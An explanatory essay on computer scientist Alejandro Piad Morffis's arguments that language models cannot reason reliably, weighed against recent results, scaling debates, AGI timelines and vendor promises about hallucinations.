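# Alejandro Piad Morffis on AI hype and claims that AGI is near

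## Who Piad Morffis is and which claims are in dispute

Alejandro Piad Morffis is a computer scientist at the University of Havana and the author of Mostly Harmless Ideas, a newsletter about computing and artificial intelligence. His essays argue against two beliefs that are often held together: that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is only a few years away, and that larger versions of today's language models will be enough to reach it.

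In his profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, Piad Morffis lists a doctorate in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and in knowledge discovery, the automatic extraction of facts from text. He teaches programming, compilers and AI. The papers listed by the university's AI research group match this background. In 2019 he and two colleagues published a collection of annotated texts for extracting medical knowledge, and he co-wrote the overviews of a research competition on the same problem in 2019 and 2020. Other papers deal with detecting fake news and with automated machine learning, software that chooses and tunes a learning method for non-specialists.

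Piad Morffis also builds language models. His ten-minute conference talk in October 2025, *Continual Pretraining of a Small Language Model on Cuban Spanish Corpora* (Piad Morffis, 2025), was about training an existing model further on Cuban text. He is one of four authors of *Cecilia 2B v0.1* (Estevanell-Valladares, Estevez-Velarde and colleagues, 2025), a model released with a request that users understand its limitations. CiberCuba's *Díaz-Canel visits the University of Havana to discuss artificial intelligence* (2026) credits the model, under the name CecilIA, to the university's mathematics and computer science faculty. He therefore has direct experience building language models, though at a far smaller scale than the leading companies. His group's publication list, which runs to 2021, is nearly all applied work and contains no theorem about what language models can or cannot compute,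 so his technical argument has to be judged on its own reasoning.

Piad Morffis uses his newsletter to teach. On Sidestack, a directory of newsletters, he describes it as "Democratizing knowledge one post at a time", with computer science, AI, education and philosophy as the subjects. In September 2025 it was called The Computist Journal, and he published tutorials on algorithms and Python there alongside essays on truth and on whether machines can think. He does not think the technology is useless, and he has drafted a book for general readers, *Mostly Harmless AI*, in which he promises to explain how language models work and "how to get the best out of them".

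### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Its developers set those values by having the network predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes how such a model answers by treating it as a Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical theory, which reads and writes symbols on tapes. Software first cuts the user's text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns those numbers into longer lists of numbers and passes them through its layers. Some operations in the layers, known as attention, relate the tokens in a limited window of recent text to one another, and others transform the result. The model then outputs a probability for every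 token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token, turns it back into characters and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats with the longer text until the model produces a stop marker. In this scheme the parameters sit on a separate tape that none of the steps writes to, so the model learns nothing lasting while it answers.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Cuba is", and the model gives "Havana" a probability of 0.92 and divides the remaining 0.08 among other tokens (the figures are invented). A system that always takes the likeliest token will write "Havana" every time. *Understanding LLM Failures* assumes this rule for simplicity, but notes that real models typically use sampling: they choose at random according to the probabilities, so "Havana" would come up about 92 times in 100. For a whole text of n tokens the probabilities multiply:

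P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The formula has no separate term for truth, so a true sentence gets a high probability only to the extent that training has made it likely.

Developers usually train the network further so that it answers questions and carries out tasks. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, using the same token-by-token cycle. The product a customer buys often includes more than the model, such as a search engine, a calculator or a verifier, which is a separate program that tests whether an output is correct. An argument about the network alone may not apply to the whole product.

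Scaling means improving models by adding parameters, training data and computation without changing the basic design. A bigger model runs through the same cycle as a small one but produces better probabilities. The dispute is over how much these improvements can achieve.

### Three claims that "AI hype" runs together

People who complain about AI hype may be objecting to a forecast about AGI, a theory of how to build it, or the advertising for this year's products. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others.

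The timeline claim is that AGI will arrive within a few years. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* collects industry statements of this claim, including one from January 2025 by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and criticises the air of inevitability around them. The claim is hard to test because AGI is loosely defined. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, reports that most working definitions require the breadth of human cognitive performance. It lists as still in dispute whether the system must have a body, whether it must learn from as few examples as a person needs, and whether being able to replace people economically is enough. A program that works only with text could never meet the first requirement, while the last would be judged from labour statistics. Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, argues that the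 best current systems already meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. If that is right, two forecasters can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

The scaling claim is the theory that more parameters, data and computation will produce AGI with no change of basic design. *Is generality just a bag of capabilities*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses "scaling hypothesis" to mean that capabilities improve predictably as those three inputs grow, and points out that this suggests generality may emerge from scaling whether or not anyone sets out to build it. That suggestion goes further than the hypothesis. A forecaster can use a smooth curve to estimate how the next model will do on the tasks used to plot the curve, but not to determine whether those tasks add up to general intelligence.

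The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's list of fallacies in thinking about AI begins with the belief that narrow AI lies on a continuum with general AI. Her slides also quote two people on how much hardware human-level ability would take. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares the trillions of connections in a brain with the billions in the largest networks of the time, concludes that the field is "a few orders of magnitude off" and trusts the hardware engineers to close the distance. That is close to the scaling claim. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes a weaker claim that is easily confused with it. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second are enough to match the brain's performance, assuming the right software, "which may be very hard to create". Someone who rejects the scaling claim could still accept Carlsmith's estimate, because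 it leaves open how that software would be designed.

The product claim, made in advertising, is that today's systems already do what their sellers say. Because it concerns the present, anyone with access can test it, one product and one task at a time. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes how a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026. That is strong evidence that a model can do research mathematics, as a seller might claim, but almost none that an office assistant can run a payroll without supervision. The same article calls the science of what such models are doing "far from settled", so a product can do what its maker promised while researchers still disagree about whether it reasons.

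In practice, too, one of the three claims can be true while another is false. A new design might bring AGI in three years, which would make the timeline claim true and the scaling claim false. Scaling might work in principle but need more chips and electricity than anyone can supply for decades. A company can oversell a chatbot in either case. Piad Morffis's best-known argument, that language models cannot reason reliably, bears most directly on the scaling claim. It counts against the timeline claim only if one also assumes that no alternative to scaling will be found soon.

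### The texts

Piad Morffis makes his technical argument in two essays. "Why Large Language Models Cannot (Still) Actually Reason" appeared on his newsletter. daily.dev, a site that gathers posts for programmers, has an undated summary of it, with a list of contents that covers why the models fail, ways of improving them, and self-critique, in which a model checks its own answer. *The Insurmountable Problem of Formal Reasoning in Large Language Models* appeared on 25 February 2025 in the technology writer Michael Spencer's newsletter. Its subtitle includes the claim that language models cannot truly reason "and maybe never will".

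The two titles differ in strength. "Still" and "maybe" leave room for a later model to succeed, but an "insurmountable" problem is one that no later model will overcome. Better performance could make "still" out of date, but it would overturn "insurmountable" only if it came from the kind of system that the argument covers. The February essay also belongs to a particular moment. Spencer's subtitle mentions Claude 3.7, then a new Anthropic model, and the mathematical result that Quanta Magazine describes came fifteen months later.

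In several 2025 posts, Piad Morffis widens his subject from reasoning to AI as a whole. "Forget AGI, Let's Aim for General-Purpose AI Instead" (9 July) is subtitled "A level-headed alternative to the grand narrative of Silicon Valley". In the title he proposes what to build, but he gives no date for anything. "The Era of AI is Here" (29 August) has a subtitle about AI becoming the mediator of all human interactions "and why that is so scary", which suggests that he doesn't expect the technology to fizzle out. "The Four Fallacies of Modern AI" (10 September) builds on Mitchell's list, and in its subtitle he argues that believing in the fallacies "Hinders Progress".

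### Techno-pragmatism

*The Techno-Pragmatist Manifesto*, which Piad Morffis published on the newsletter on 28 December 2023, sets out the general attitude behind these later posts. A Google discussion group later reposted it in full. Techno-pragmatism is his name for judging each technology on evidence, without assuming that progress must end well or badly.

The blogger Dave Karpf also called himself a "tech pragmatist", in a dispute over the venture investor Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto. He argued that Noah Smith, an economics writer who had defended Andreessen, was one too. Piad Morffis names no opponents. His manifesto begins with what technology has achieved against hunger, illiteracy and disease, then turns to its costs: strained natural resources, threatened institutions, and a large part of humanity that has shared little in the gains. Some people conclude from the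 costs that collapse is unavoidable, while others conclude from the achievements that free markets, left alone, will make everything turn out for the best. He rejects both views because they treat the outcome as fixed. He holds that societies can choose among many futures and have a responsibility to base that choice on evidence.

Piad Morffis qualifies most of the beliefs that follow. He thinks technology can bring net gains if people deploy it responsibly and make it accessible, but society should discourage or even ban particular applications when there is enough evidence of harm. Markets drive innovation, but some problems are too important to leave to them. Reason is an effective way to gain knowledge, but it needs empirical validation, since no plan "survives its encounter with reality". Few readers would reject beliefs this moderate, and the beliefs alone would not settle many real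 disputes. For example, he does not say how much evidence of harm would justify a ban.

Researchers who sign the commitments also promise to follow the truth whether or not it confirms their assumptions, to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and to submit their work to qualified peers who can replicate or refute it. Technologists promise to weigh risks and benefits before recommending wide adoption, whatever their own part in the development. The promise to disclose conflicts makes Piad Morffis's own interests relevant too, though they are small. He sells an early draft of his book for $25 and has helped to build a language model, so he gains a little if people find such models useful, but he has no obvious interest in persuading them that AGI is near.

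The manifesto never mentions AI or AGI. It sets out a method of judgment and makes no forecast, so reading it as an early statement of scepticism about AGI would be a mistake. The LessWrong post on generality distinguishes social inevitability, in which competition forces somebody to build AGI, from technical inevitability, in which generality emerges from scaling whatever anyone intends. When Piad Morffis writes that the future is not predetermined, he contradicts the social kind but not the technical kind, because civic responsibility has no effect on whether a larger network would be generally intelligent. A techno-pragmatist could therefore expect AGI in two years and still campaign for laws to govern it.

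One of the commitments does bear on the later essays. Piad Morffis defines techno-pragmatism partly as the "unending, tireless reevaluation of one's position towards any specific technology". Language models have changed a great deal since February 2025, so by his own standard he has to check any argument about what they can never do against what they have done since.

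## Why larger language models would still not reason reliably

### What counts as reasoning

Piad Morffis appears to hold language models to the demanding standard of deduction, which means reaching a conclusion from premises by valid steps, however many the problem takes. According to *Why large language models cannot still actually reason*, daily.dev's summary of his earlier essay, the models write text that resembles human reasoning but often fail at "complex tasks requiring deep logical deductions", and they cannot perform open-ended reasoning consistently. His later essay has "formal reasoning" in its title, which also points to deduction.

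That definition is not yet precise. If reasoning means reaching valid conclusions on hard problems, a model can show that it reasons by solving some. But if it means following a procedure that cannot go wrong, human mathematicians don't reason either, and no number of solved problems would show that a model does.

The earlier essay gives three reasons why models fall short: they generate words partly at random, they do a fixed amount of computation, and they have finite memory. All three concern the models' design, so adding parameters would not remove them. The later essay, in Spencer's newsletter, is worded more strongly, but the earlier one already treats the limits as fundamental, which means they would apply to better models too. If its reasons are sound, they support the claim that these models will "never" reason reliably, as well as the claim that they "still" do not.

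### Sampling and accumulated error

At each step the system picks the next token by sampling, so there is always some chance of a wrong pick, and a long deduction gives it many chances. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a deduction takes 100 steps, that each step comes out right 99% of the time, and that the steps are independent. The probability that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

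A model that rarely makes a mistake would therefore get the whole deduction wrong nearly two times in three. A larger model would presumably make fewer mistakes. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would complete the 100 steps about 90% of the time, but its success rate would fall back to 37% over 1,000 steps. On these assumptions, scaling lengthens the arguments that a model can usually complete, but the model would still usually fail on sufficiently long ones.

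Checking each step raises the chance that all 100 succeed. Suppose a perfect verifier catches every wrong step and never rejects a right one, and the model gets one fresh attempt at each step it gets wrong. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. All 100 steps succeed with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

This result depends heavily on the attempts being independent and the verifier being perfect. The following invented cases show what happens when either assumption weakens.

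| Checking, for 100 steps that are each right 99% of the time at the first attempt | Chance that every step ends up right |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Perfect verifier, one independent retry | 99% |
| Perfect verifier, but half of the errors come from a misconception that the retry repeats | 60% |
| Independent retry, but the verifier misses one wrong step in ten | 90% |

Real errors are rarely independent. A model that has misread a problem will probably misread it again on the second attempt. It may also repair a slip ten lines later, which the simple multiplication does not account for, so 37% could be too low as well as too high. A nearly perfect verifier exists for formal proofs, because a proof checker such as Lean tests every step against fixed rules, though somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Nobody has a comparable program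 for legal arguments or medical diagnoses.

Sampling is not really the source of the errors. If developers switch it off, the model gives the same answer to a prompt every time, even when that answer is wrong because training made a wrong token the most likely one.

Randomness can even help. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts will produce at least one solution more than 99% of the time, and a good verifier can pick it out. Computer scientists have long relied on randomised methods such as the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a number is prime. Each round misses a composite number at most one time in four, so 20 independent rounds bring the risk below one in a trillion. Mathematicians have proved the bound of one in four, but nobody has proved a comparable bound for a language model's steps in open-ended reasoning. Piad Morffis's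 argument is stronger when based on that missing bound than when based on randomness.

### Fixed computation per token

A standard language model does the same amount of arithmetic to produce a token from any input of a given length. A common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters would perform about 200 billion operations for the next token, plus an amount for attention that grows with the length of the text. It does this whether the token completes "The capital of Cuba is" or answers a difficult logic puzzle. If the puzzle needs more computation than that, the model cannot complete it before answering.

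Jonathan Marcus made this argument before Piad Morffis's 2025 essay, in *LLMs and computation complexity*, posted on LessWrong in April 2023. One of his examples was chess. He argued that a language model cannot search the tree of possible moves deeply enough to compete with Stockfish, a leading chess program. He allowed that a model permitted to "think out loud" might search a few positions per second and play like a human.

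A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Each token sends the text through the whole network again, so generating 1,000 of them takes roughly 1,000 times the computation of a single token. The text also stores partial results that later steps can read, just as paper lets most people multiply two six-digit numbers that few could multiply in their heads. A chapter summary from Manning, a publisher of programming books, attributes the benefit of intermediate tokens mainly to this extra computation, or to their resemblance to the teaching material in the training data. Quanta Magazine reports the researcher William Merrill's point that the steps need not make sense to a reader. A tidy chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model reached its answer by the steps it wrote down.

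A chain of thought adds computation only in proportion to its length, though, and some problems seem to need far more. The usual example is 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. That is about 10¹⁵ for 50 variables, and every ten additional variables multiply the number by about a thousand.

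*Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2025) tested models on this problem. Randomly generated 3-SAT problems change abruptly from nearly always solvable to nearly always unsolvable as the number of conditions per variable rises, and the hardest ones lie near that change. The paper varied the difficulty in this way, found that the models did poorly on the harder problems, and concluded that they were "incapable of performing true reasoning". That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because a model that reasons with limited computation could also score lower on harder problems. Specialised 3-SAT programs also struggle most near the change, and a person with limited time would do worse there too.

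Specialised programs can solve 3-SAT without trying most of the combinations, and nobody has proved that every method must be slow. Whether any method can solve it in polynomial time, such as n³ steps, is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

The fixed-computation argument does not depend on 3-SAT being hard, because computer scientists proved in the 1960s that for any reasonable time limit, some problems cannot be solved within it but can be solved within a longer one. But this theorem applies to every computer. It limits what a model can work out in one token, or in any fixed number of tokens, and gives no reason to think that a model with a long chain of thought is more limited than an ordinary program using the same amount of computation.

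### Finite memory

Piad Morffis also argues, according to daily.dev, that language models are very large finite automata and not Turing-complete systems. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory, while a Turing-complete system can carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. For example, to check whether every opening bracket in a text has a closing one, a machine has to count the brackets still open. An automaton with 1,000 states must confuse some of the 1,001 counts from 0 to 1,000, because each count needs its own state.

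The classification is correct for a model with a fixed window of text, as in the scheme of *Understanding LLM Failures*. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the window holds 100,000 of them, there are at most about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different full windows. That number is finite, but so large that a text with enough brackets to exhaust the states would never fit in the window, so the bracket argument does not matter in practice.

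Every physical computer is also finite. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, so its memory can be in 2 to the power of 137 billion states. Programmers still treat it as a Turing-complete machine, since they can add storage when they need it without rewriting the program. Part of Piad Morffis's argument still holds, because a language model is harder to extend. A user can plug a second disk into a laptop, but cannot lengthen a model's context window at will and expect it to use the extra text well. The model also stores nothing in its parameters while it answers.

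A Turing machine consists of a finite automaton and an unlimited tape. The automaton reads a symbol, writes another, moves along the tape and changes state. Even if the network is a finite automaton, what a system containing it can compute depends on whether the system has something to use as a tape. A chain of thought is an obvious candidate.

Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) worked out when this is so, in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A language model produces a probability distribution over texts, whereas an ordinary Turing machine accepts or rejects an input, so they compared the models with probabilistic Turing machines, which make random choices as they run. The results depend on numerical precision, the number of digits the network keeps in its calculations:

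- Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one token at a time, remain equivalent to probabilistic finite automata if their precision is fixed, even with a chain of thought.
- Recurrent networks whose precision grows in proportion to the length of the text can match any probabilistic Turing machine.
- Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, can do so if their precision grows with the logarithm of the length.

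Logarithmic growth is slow, so numbering a million positions takes only 20 binary digits and numbering a trillion takes 40. Still, real models run at a fixed precision, and the transformer result also requires an unlimited chain of thought that the network can keep reading. The theorem proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that training on text will find them or that a model with them will answer correctly. Piad Morffis is therefore right about any particular model with a fixed window and fixed precision, but his claim is also true of a laptop.

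### Chain of thought, self-critique and tools

In the same summary, Piad Morffis calls chain of thought and self-critique promising but insufficient. External tools can help, but in his view the underlying randomness remains.

He doubts chain of thought because, by his own arguments, extra steps relieve the shortage of computation but each one is another chance to make a mistake. Early evidence seemed to support him. In January 2025, Quanta Magazine reported on tests by Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues, who gave models versions of a puzzle that *Life International* printed in 1962. Fifteen sentences describe five houses, their inhabitants and pets, and the reader has to work out who owns the zebra. The models largely failed at this kind of multistep deduction.

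Six months later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that both did so without tools such as a calculator or proof checker. This is good evidence that a chain of thought can help a model complete long and unfamiliar deductions. However, contest problems are much shorter than research problems, and we can learn little about the rate of error from a few successes.

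As the table above shows, the model that checks an answer in self-critique has the same parameters as the model that wrote it, so it may well make the same mistake. But checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Anyone can test a proposed answer to a 3-SAT problem by going through the conditions one by one, even if finding the answer took hours. How much self-critique helps therefore depends on the task, and calling it "insufficient" in general is fair only if the aim is certainty.

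Tools do more than the other repairs, because they can supply exact calculation and additional memory. A dispute from 2025 shows how much they might help. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models' performance collapsed beyond a certain level of complexity on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Ten discs require at least 1,023 moves, so a model that got each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, would finish without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, replied that Shojaee and colleagues had confused reasoning with execution. They called the collapse an "agentic gap", because the models had to write out their moves as text and could not run a program. In their demonstration, a model that had declared a puzzle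 impossible when limited to text solved it, and harder versions of it, once it had tools.

A short program for the Tower of Hanoi is correct for any number of discs, so a model that writes one avoids the thousand chances to make a mistake, but it still has to write the right program. Other tools have the same limit. A calculator will correctly multiply the wrong two numbers if the model enters them, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Piad Morffis is right that randomness remains when the model decides what to give the tool. But a developer can often arrange the work so that the model makes few such decisions and a person can review them.

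### A test from research mathematics

Mathematical research is a hard test of the whole argument because it requires long deductions, and one false step can ruin a proof. A general-purpose OpenAI model passed this test in May 2026 by solving a famous open problem in a single attempt, as Quanta Magazine reports.

The limits on computation and memory never ruled that out. A search can take an astronomical number of steps, while a proof may be short enough to fit in a paper. For the same reason, a model that would fail to solve a large 3-SAT problem by writing out the steps might still find a better method for solving such problems.

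That success refutes the claim that language models cannot solve hard problems by deduction. Piad Morffis's arguments were about which problems the models would fail to solve. If a system can settle an open research problem by matching patterns, then saying that it does not truly reason no longer predicts those failures.

One solved problem does not refute the claim that a model's output comes without a guarantee of correctness, because it doesn't show how often the same model produces faulty proofs. A long proof can hide a small error of the kind the sampling argument predicts, such as a wrong sign. Somebody still has to check each proof by hand or put it into a form that a program such as Lean can test.

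In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, the critic Gary Marcus concludes from a review of models' reasoning failures that language models are the wrong approach and that companies should look for alternatives. A list of failures is good evidence that models are unreliable, but it cannot show that the failures are incurable, or that a model that fails on some easy problems will also fail on hard ones. The result of May 2026 counts against the second claim.

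The missing guarantee matters more when answers are hard to check. In mathematics, a verifier can discard thousands of bad attempts and keep one good proof, so a model that is usually wrong can still be very useful. A hospital that asks for a diagnosis has no such filter and may have to act on the first answer. A larger model would make fewer mistakes in both settings, but the hospital would still have no easy way to detect those that remained.

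## AGI timelines, marketing claims and what progress would require

Piad Morffis's technical essays are about reasoning. A reader can draw a conclusion about AGI from them only by adding a premise about what general intelligence requires.

### What Piad Morffis has written about AGI

In his post of 9 July 2025, Piad Morffis opposes the "grand narrative of Silicon Valley", which is a way of talking about AGI rather than one company's forecast. In September he complained that the fallacies on Mitchell's list hinder progress. This complaint is about how such beliefs affect research, and it does not depend on whether AGI is five or fifty years away. In his August post he worried that AI will come to mediate all human interactions, which could happen even if AI never becomes generally intelligent.

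The two reasoning essays are about language models' apparent abilities. daily.dev's summary of the earlier one ends by advising caution in interpreting these abilities and doesn't mention AGI. That summary, the titles and subtitles of the 2025 posts, and *The Techno-Pragmatist Manifesto* give no date or probability for AGI. They are compatible with believing either that AGI is ten years away or that it is impossible.

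### From unreliable reasoning to the limits of scaling

The technical argument leads to a conclusion about scaling in four steps:

1. A generally intelligent system must reason reliably.
2. Language models cannot reason reliably, because of their design.
3. Scaling does not change the design.
4. Scaling alone will therefore not produce general intelligence.

Only the claim about language models' design comes directly from the summary of his essay. The rest is a reconstruction of how that claim could count against the scaling claim. The argument is valid, and scaling by definition leaves the design unchanged. The weak point is the word "reliably", which must mean the same thing in the premises about general intelligence and language models.

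If it means "with a guarantee of correctness", language models fail the test, but so do people. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task, and a system can match people without being infallible.

If it instead means "at least as reliably as a competent person", general intelligence plausibly does require that, but Piad Morffis's arguments no longer show that language models must fall short. Suppose a careful person gets 99.5% of the steps in a deduction right and a model gets 99.9% right. If the errors are independent, the person completes 100 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time, and the model about 90% of the time. The model is the better reasoner even though it has no guarantee of correctness. Researchers have to measure whether real models reach such rates,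 and on which tasks.

The critic Gary Marcus took the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi as evidence that their chances of reaching AGI are "truly remote", noting that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957. He concedes in Communications of the ACM that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, which take at least 255 moves, but answers that people invented computers and calculators precisely to handle long, tedious problems. It is reasonable to want that from a machine, but it is a higher standard than human ability. His answer also gives people credit for using tools. If a person who writes a program for the puzzle has solved it, then so has a model that writes one. Khan and colleagues made a similar point.

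A better defence of the premise would be that people can recover from their mistakes, and that general intelligence needs this ability more than a low error rate. A mathematician can put a proof away for a week, find the gap and ask a colleague about it. But models can also go back over their work, and none of the sampling, computation or memory arguments shows that they must do it worse than people.

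### What counts as "scaling alone"

Today's best systems differ from older ones in more than size. Quanta Magazine describes reasoning models as "specially trained cousins" of language models, and the system that solved the open mathematical problem in May 2026 was a reasoning model. Many products also put the model inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and selects the text it receives next.

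Whether these systems count for or against Piad Morffis depends on which part of them does the work.

| What produces the success | Claim that the design rules out reliable reasoning | Claim that scaling alone will reach AGI |
|---|---|---|
| A larger network, trained as before | Weaker | Stronger |
| The same network design, trained further to reason in steps | Weaker | Weaker, if the extra training was necessary |
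| A network with tools and a verifier | Unaffected, if the tools do the exact work | Weaker, if the tools were necessary |

Reasoning models complicate both sides' arguments. They still produce text token by token, so their successes are evidence against the claim that this design limits what models can do. But their developers also gave them extra training, which suggests that making models larger was not enough, although nobody has shown that a much larger model without that training would have failed.

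When language models are combined with tools and verifiers, the dispute is partly about words. Piad Morffis can say that the network itself is still unreliable and that other software catches its errors. A supporter of scaling can reply that this software is useful only because scaling made the network good enough to direct it. Zhang, in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, takes a position between the two. He thinks betting on a single network trained from end to end was right from 2017 on, but he would bet differently for the second half of this decade, partly because language models are now so good. Yet he also calls scaling "quite literally the key to everything" in deep learning. On that view, scaling is necessary but not sufficient, which is enough to conclude that scaling alone will fail but doesn't support the idea that progress is about to stop.

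### What progress would require

The daily.dev summary names no architecture that would do better than a language model with tools. But Piad Morffis's objections imply that a system should spend more computation on harder problems, have memory that it can extend and use, and check its steps with a method that does not repeat its mistakes.

One way to meet these requirements is to combine a learned model with symbolic methods, programs that manipulate explicit statements by fixed rules. For the zebra puzzle, a model could translate the fifteen English sentences into formal conditions, such as "the Englishman lives in the red house", and a solver could then look for an arrangement that satisfies all of them. Assigning five kinds of fact to five houses gives 120⁵, or about 25 billion, possible arrangements, but the solver can discard most of them in large groups. It applies its rules without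 sampling, runs for as long as the problem needs and stores its partial results in ordinary memory.

The model can still mistranslate a sentence, but some of these errors are easy to detect. The puzzle should have exactly one solution, so if the solver finds none or several, the translation is probably wrong. Few practical problems allow such an easy check. A contract may have several defensible readings, and a formal version would hide the disagreement.

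The alternative is to replace the model itself. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes two prominent researchers who think the field needs new ideas. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, said scaling language models would not be enough for human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and said the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". According to the article, some researchers blame the limits of scaling on the structure of language models, while others suspect the way developers train them.

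That disagreement affects what would answer Piad Morffis's arguments. All three are about structure, so a new training method would not answer them, however well the resulting model performed. A new structure might not satisfy him either, because it would still have finite memory, and if it made random choices he could raise the sampling objection again. A fair test for either a language model or its replacement would be its error rate on long problems.

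### Why "not by scaling" does not mean "not soon"

Suppose that AGI does need a new paradigm, a change as large as the invention of the transformer. The blog post Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. If T is the number of years since the last breakthrough, and today is equally likely to fall anywhere between that breakthrough and the next, then

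P(new paradigm within t years) = t / (T + t)

This probability is 50% when t equals T and 25% when t is a third of T. In the post, nine years have passed since the transformer, which gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, the post uses sixteen years, which gives a 25% chance within about five years.

These numbers are rough because the formula accounts only for the time elapsed, and not for how many researchers are looking or how hard the remaining problems are. A new paradigm would also need time to mature. The transformer dates from 2017, but ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. And the next breakthrough might not be the one that AGI needs. Still, on these figures the chance of a new paradigm within three years is low but far from negligible, so a sceptic about scaling needs a separate argument for long timelines.

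Current models could also shorten the search for a new architecture. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting that there is "another new architecture to find", one that would improve on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs, an older recurrent design. Altman suggested using AI to help find it. Marcus contrasts this with Altman's statement fourteen months earlier that "We now know how to build AGI", and calls the change a significant retrenchment. The two statements do contrast, but Marcus's title goes further than the quotation, because Altman said that a better architecture probably exists, not that AGI is impossible without one.

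Past forecasts give another reason for caution about long timelines. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts, other specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) made predictions about long-term risks. On average, the superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it about 9%. Models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Events with a 9% chance sometimes happen, so this result alone cannot show that forecasters generally underestimate the speed of AI progress.

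The texts above contain no dated forecast by Piad Morffis that could go into such a comparison. Anyone who took "insurmountable" in February 2025 to mean that progress on hard mathematics would soon stall was badly wrong. But mathematics is only one part of general intelligence, and its results are unusually easy to check. Success in mathematics is strong evidence that progress on tasks with easily checked results will not be slow, but weaker evidence about AGI.

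### Promises about hallucinations

Marketing claims are easier to test than forecasts of AGI if the seller says what would count as success. Promises about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, often lack such a criterion. Fortune (2023) quoted Altman's estimate that solving the problem would take "a year and a half, two years" and that people would then stop talking about it. Fortune (2024) reported that AI experts considered hallucinations "obviously solvable" and expected a solution soon. These experts included Raza Habib, the head of the AI company Humanloop.

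Altman's period ended in 2025, and researchers were still publishing work on language models' failures in 2026, so the prediction that people would stop talking about them was wrong. That doesn't settle whether hallucinations have become rare enough. "Solvable" could mean either that they become rare or that they disappear, and Piad Morffis's sampling argument counts only against a promise that they will disappear. The linguist Emily Bender, whom the 2023 article also quotes, doubted that improvement would be enough, because a language model works by "modeling the likelihood of different strings of word forms". This explains why errors occur, but not how often.

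A buyer needs to know how often a chatbot gives false answers. Suppose a company uses one to answer 50,000 customer questions a month. If one answer in 100 is false, customers get 500 false answers a month. At one in 1,000, they still get 50. That may be acceptable for questions about a shop's opening hours, but a pharmacy that gives advice on doses would have to pay someone to check the answers, which could cost more than the chatbot saves.

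### Limits inside the model and outside it

Costs of this kind are central to a different sceptical position, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) set out in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations will need that long to change how they work.

In his technical argument, Piad Morffis locates the main obstacle in the model itself, while Narayanan and Kapoor locate it mostly in the institutions that use the model. A highly reliable new model would therefore resolve much of his objection but little of theirs. A hospital that bought it would still have to retrain its staff, connect it to patient records and settle who is liable for a wrong diagnosis.

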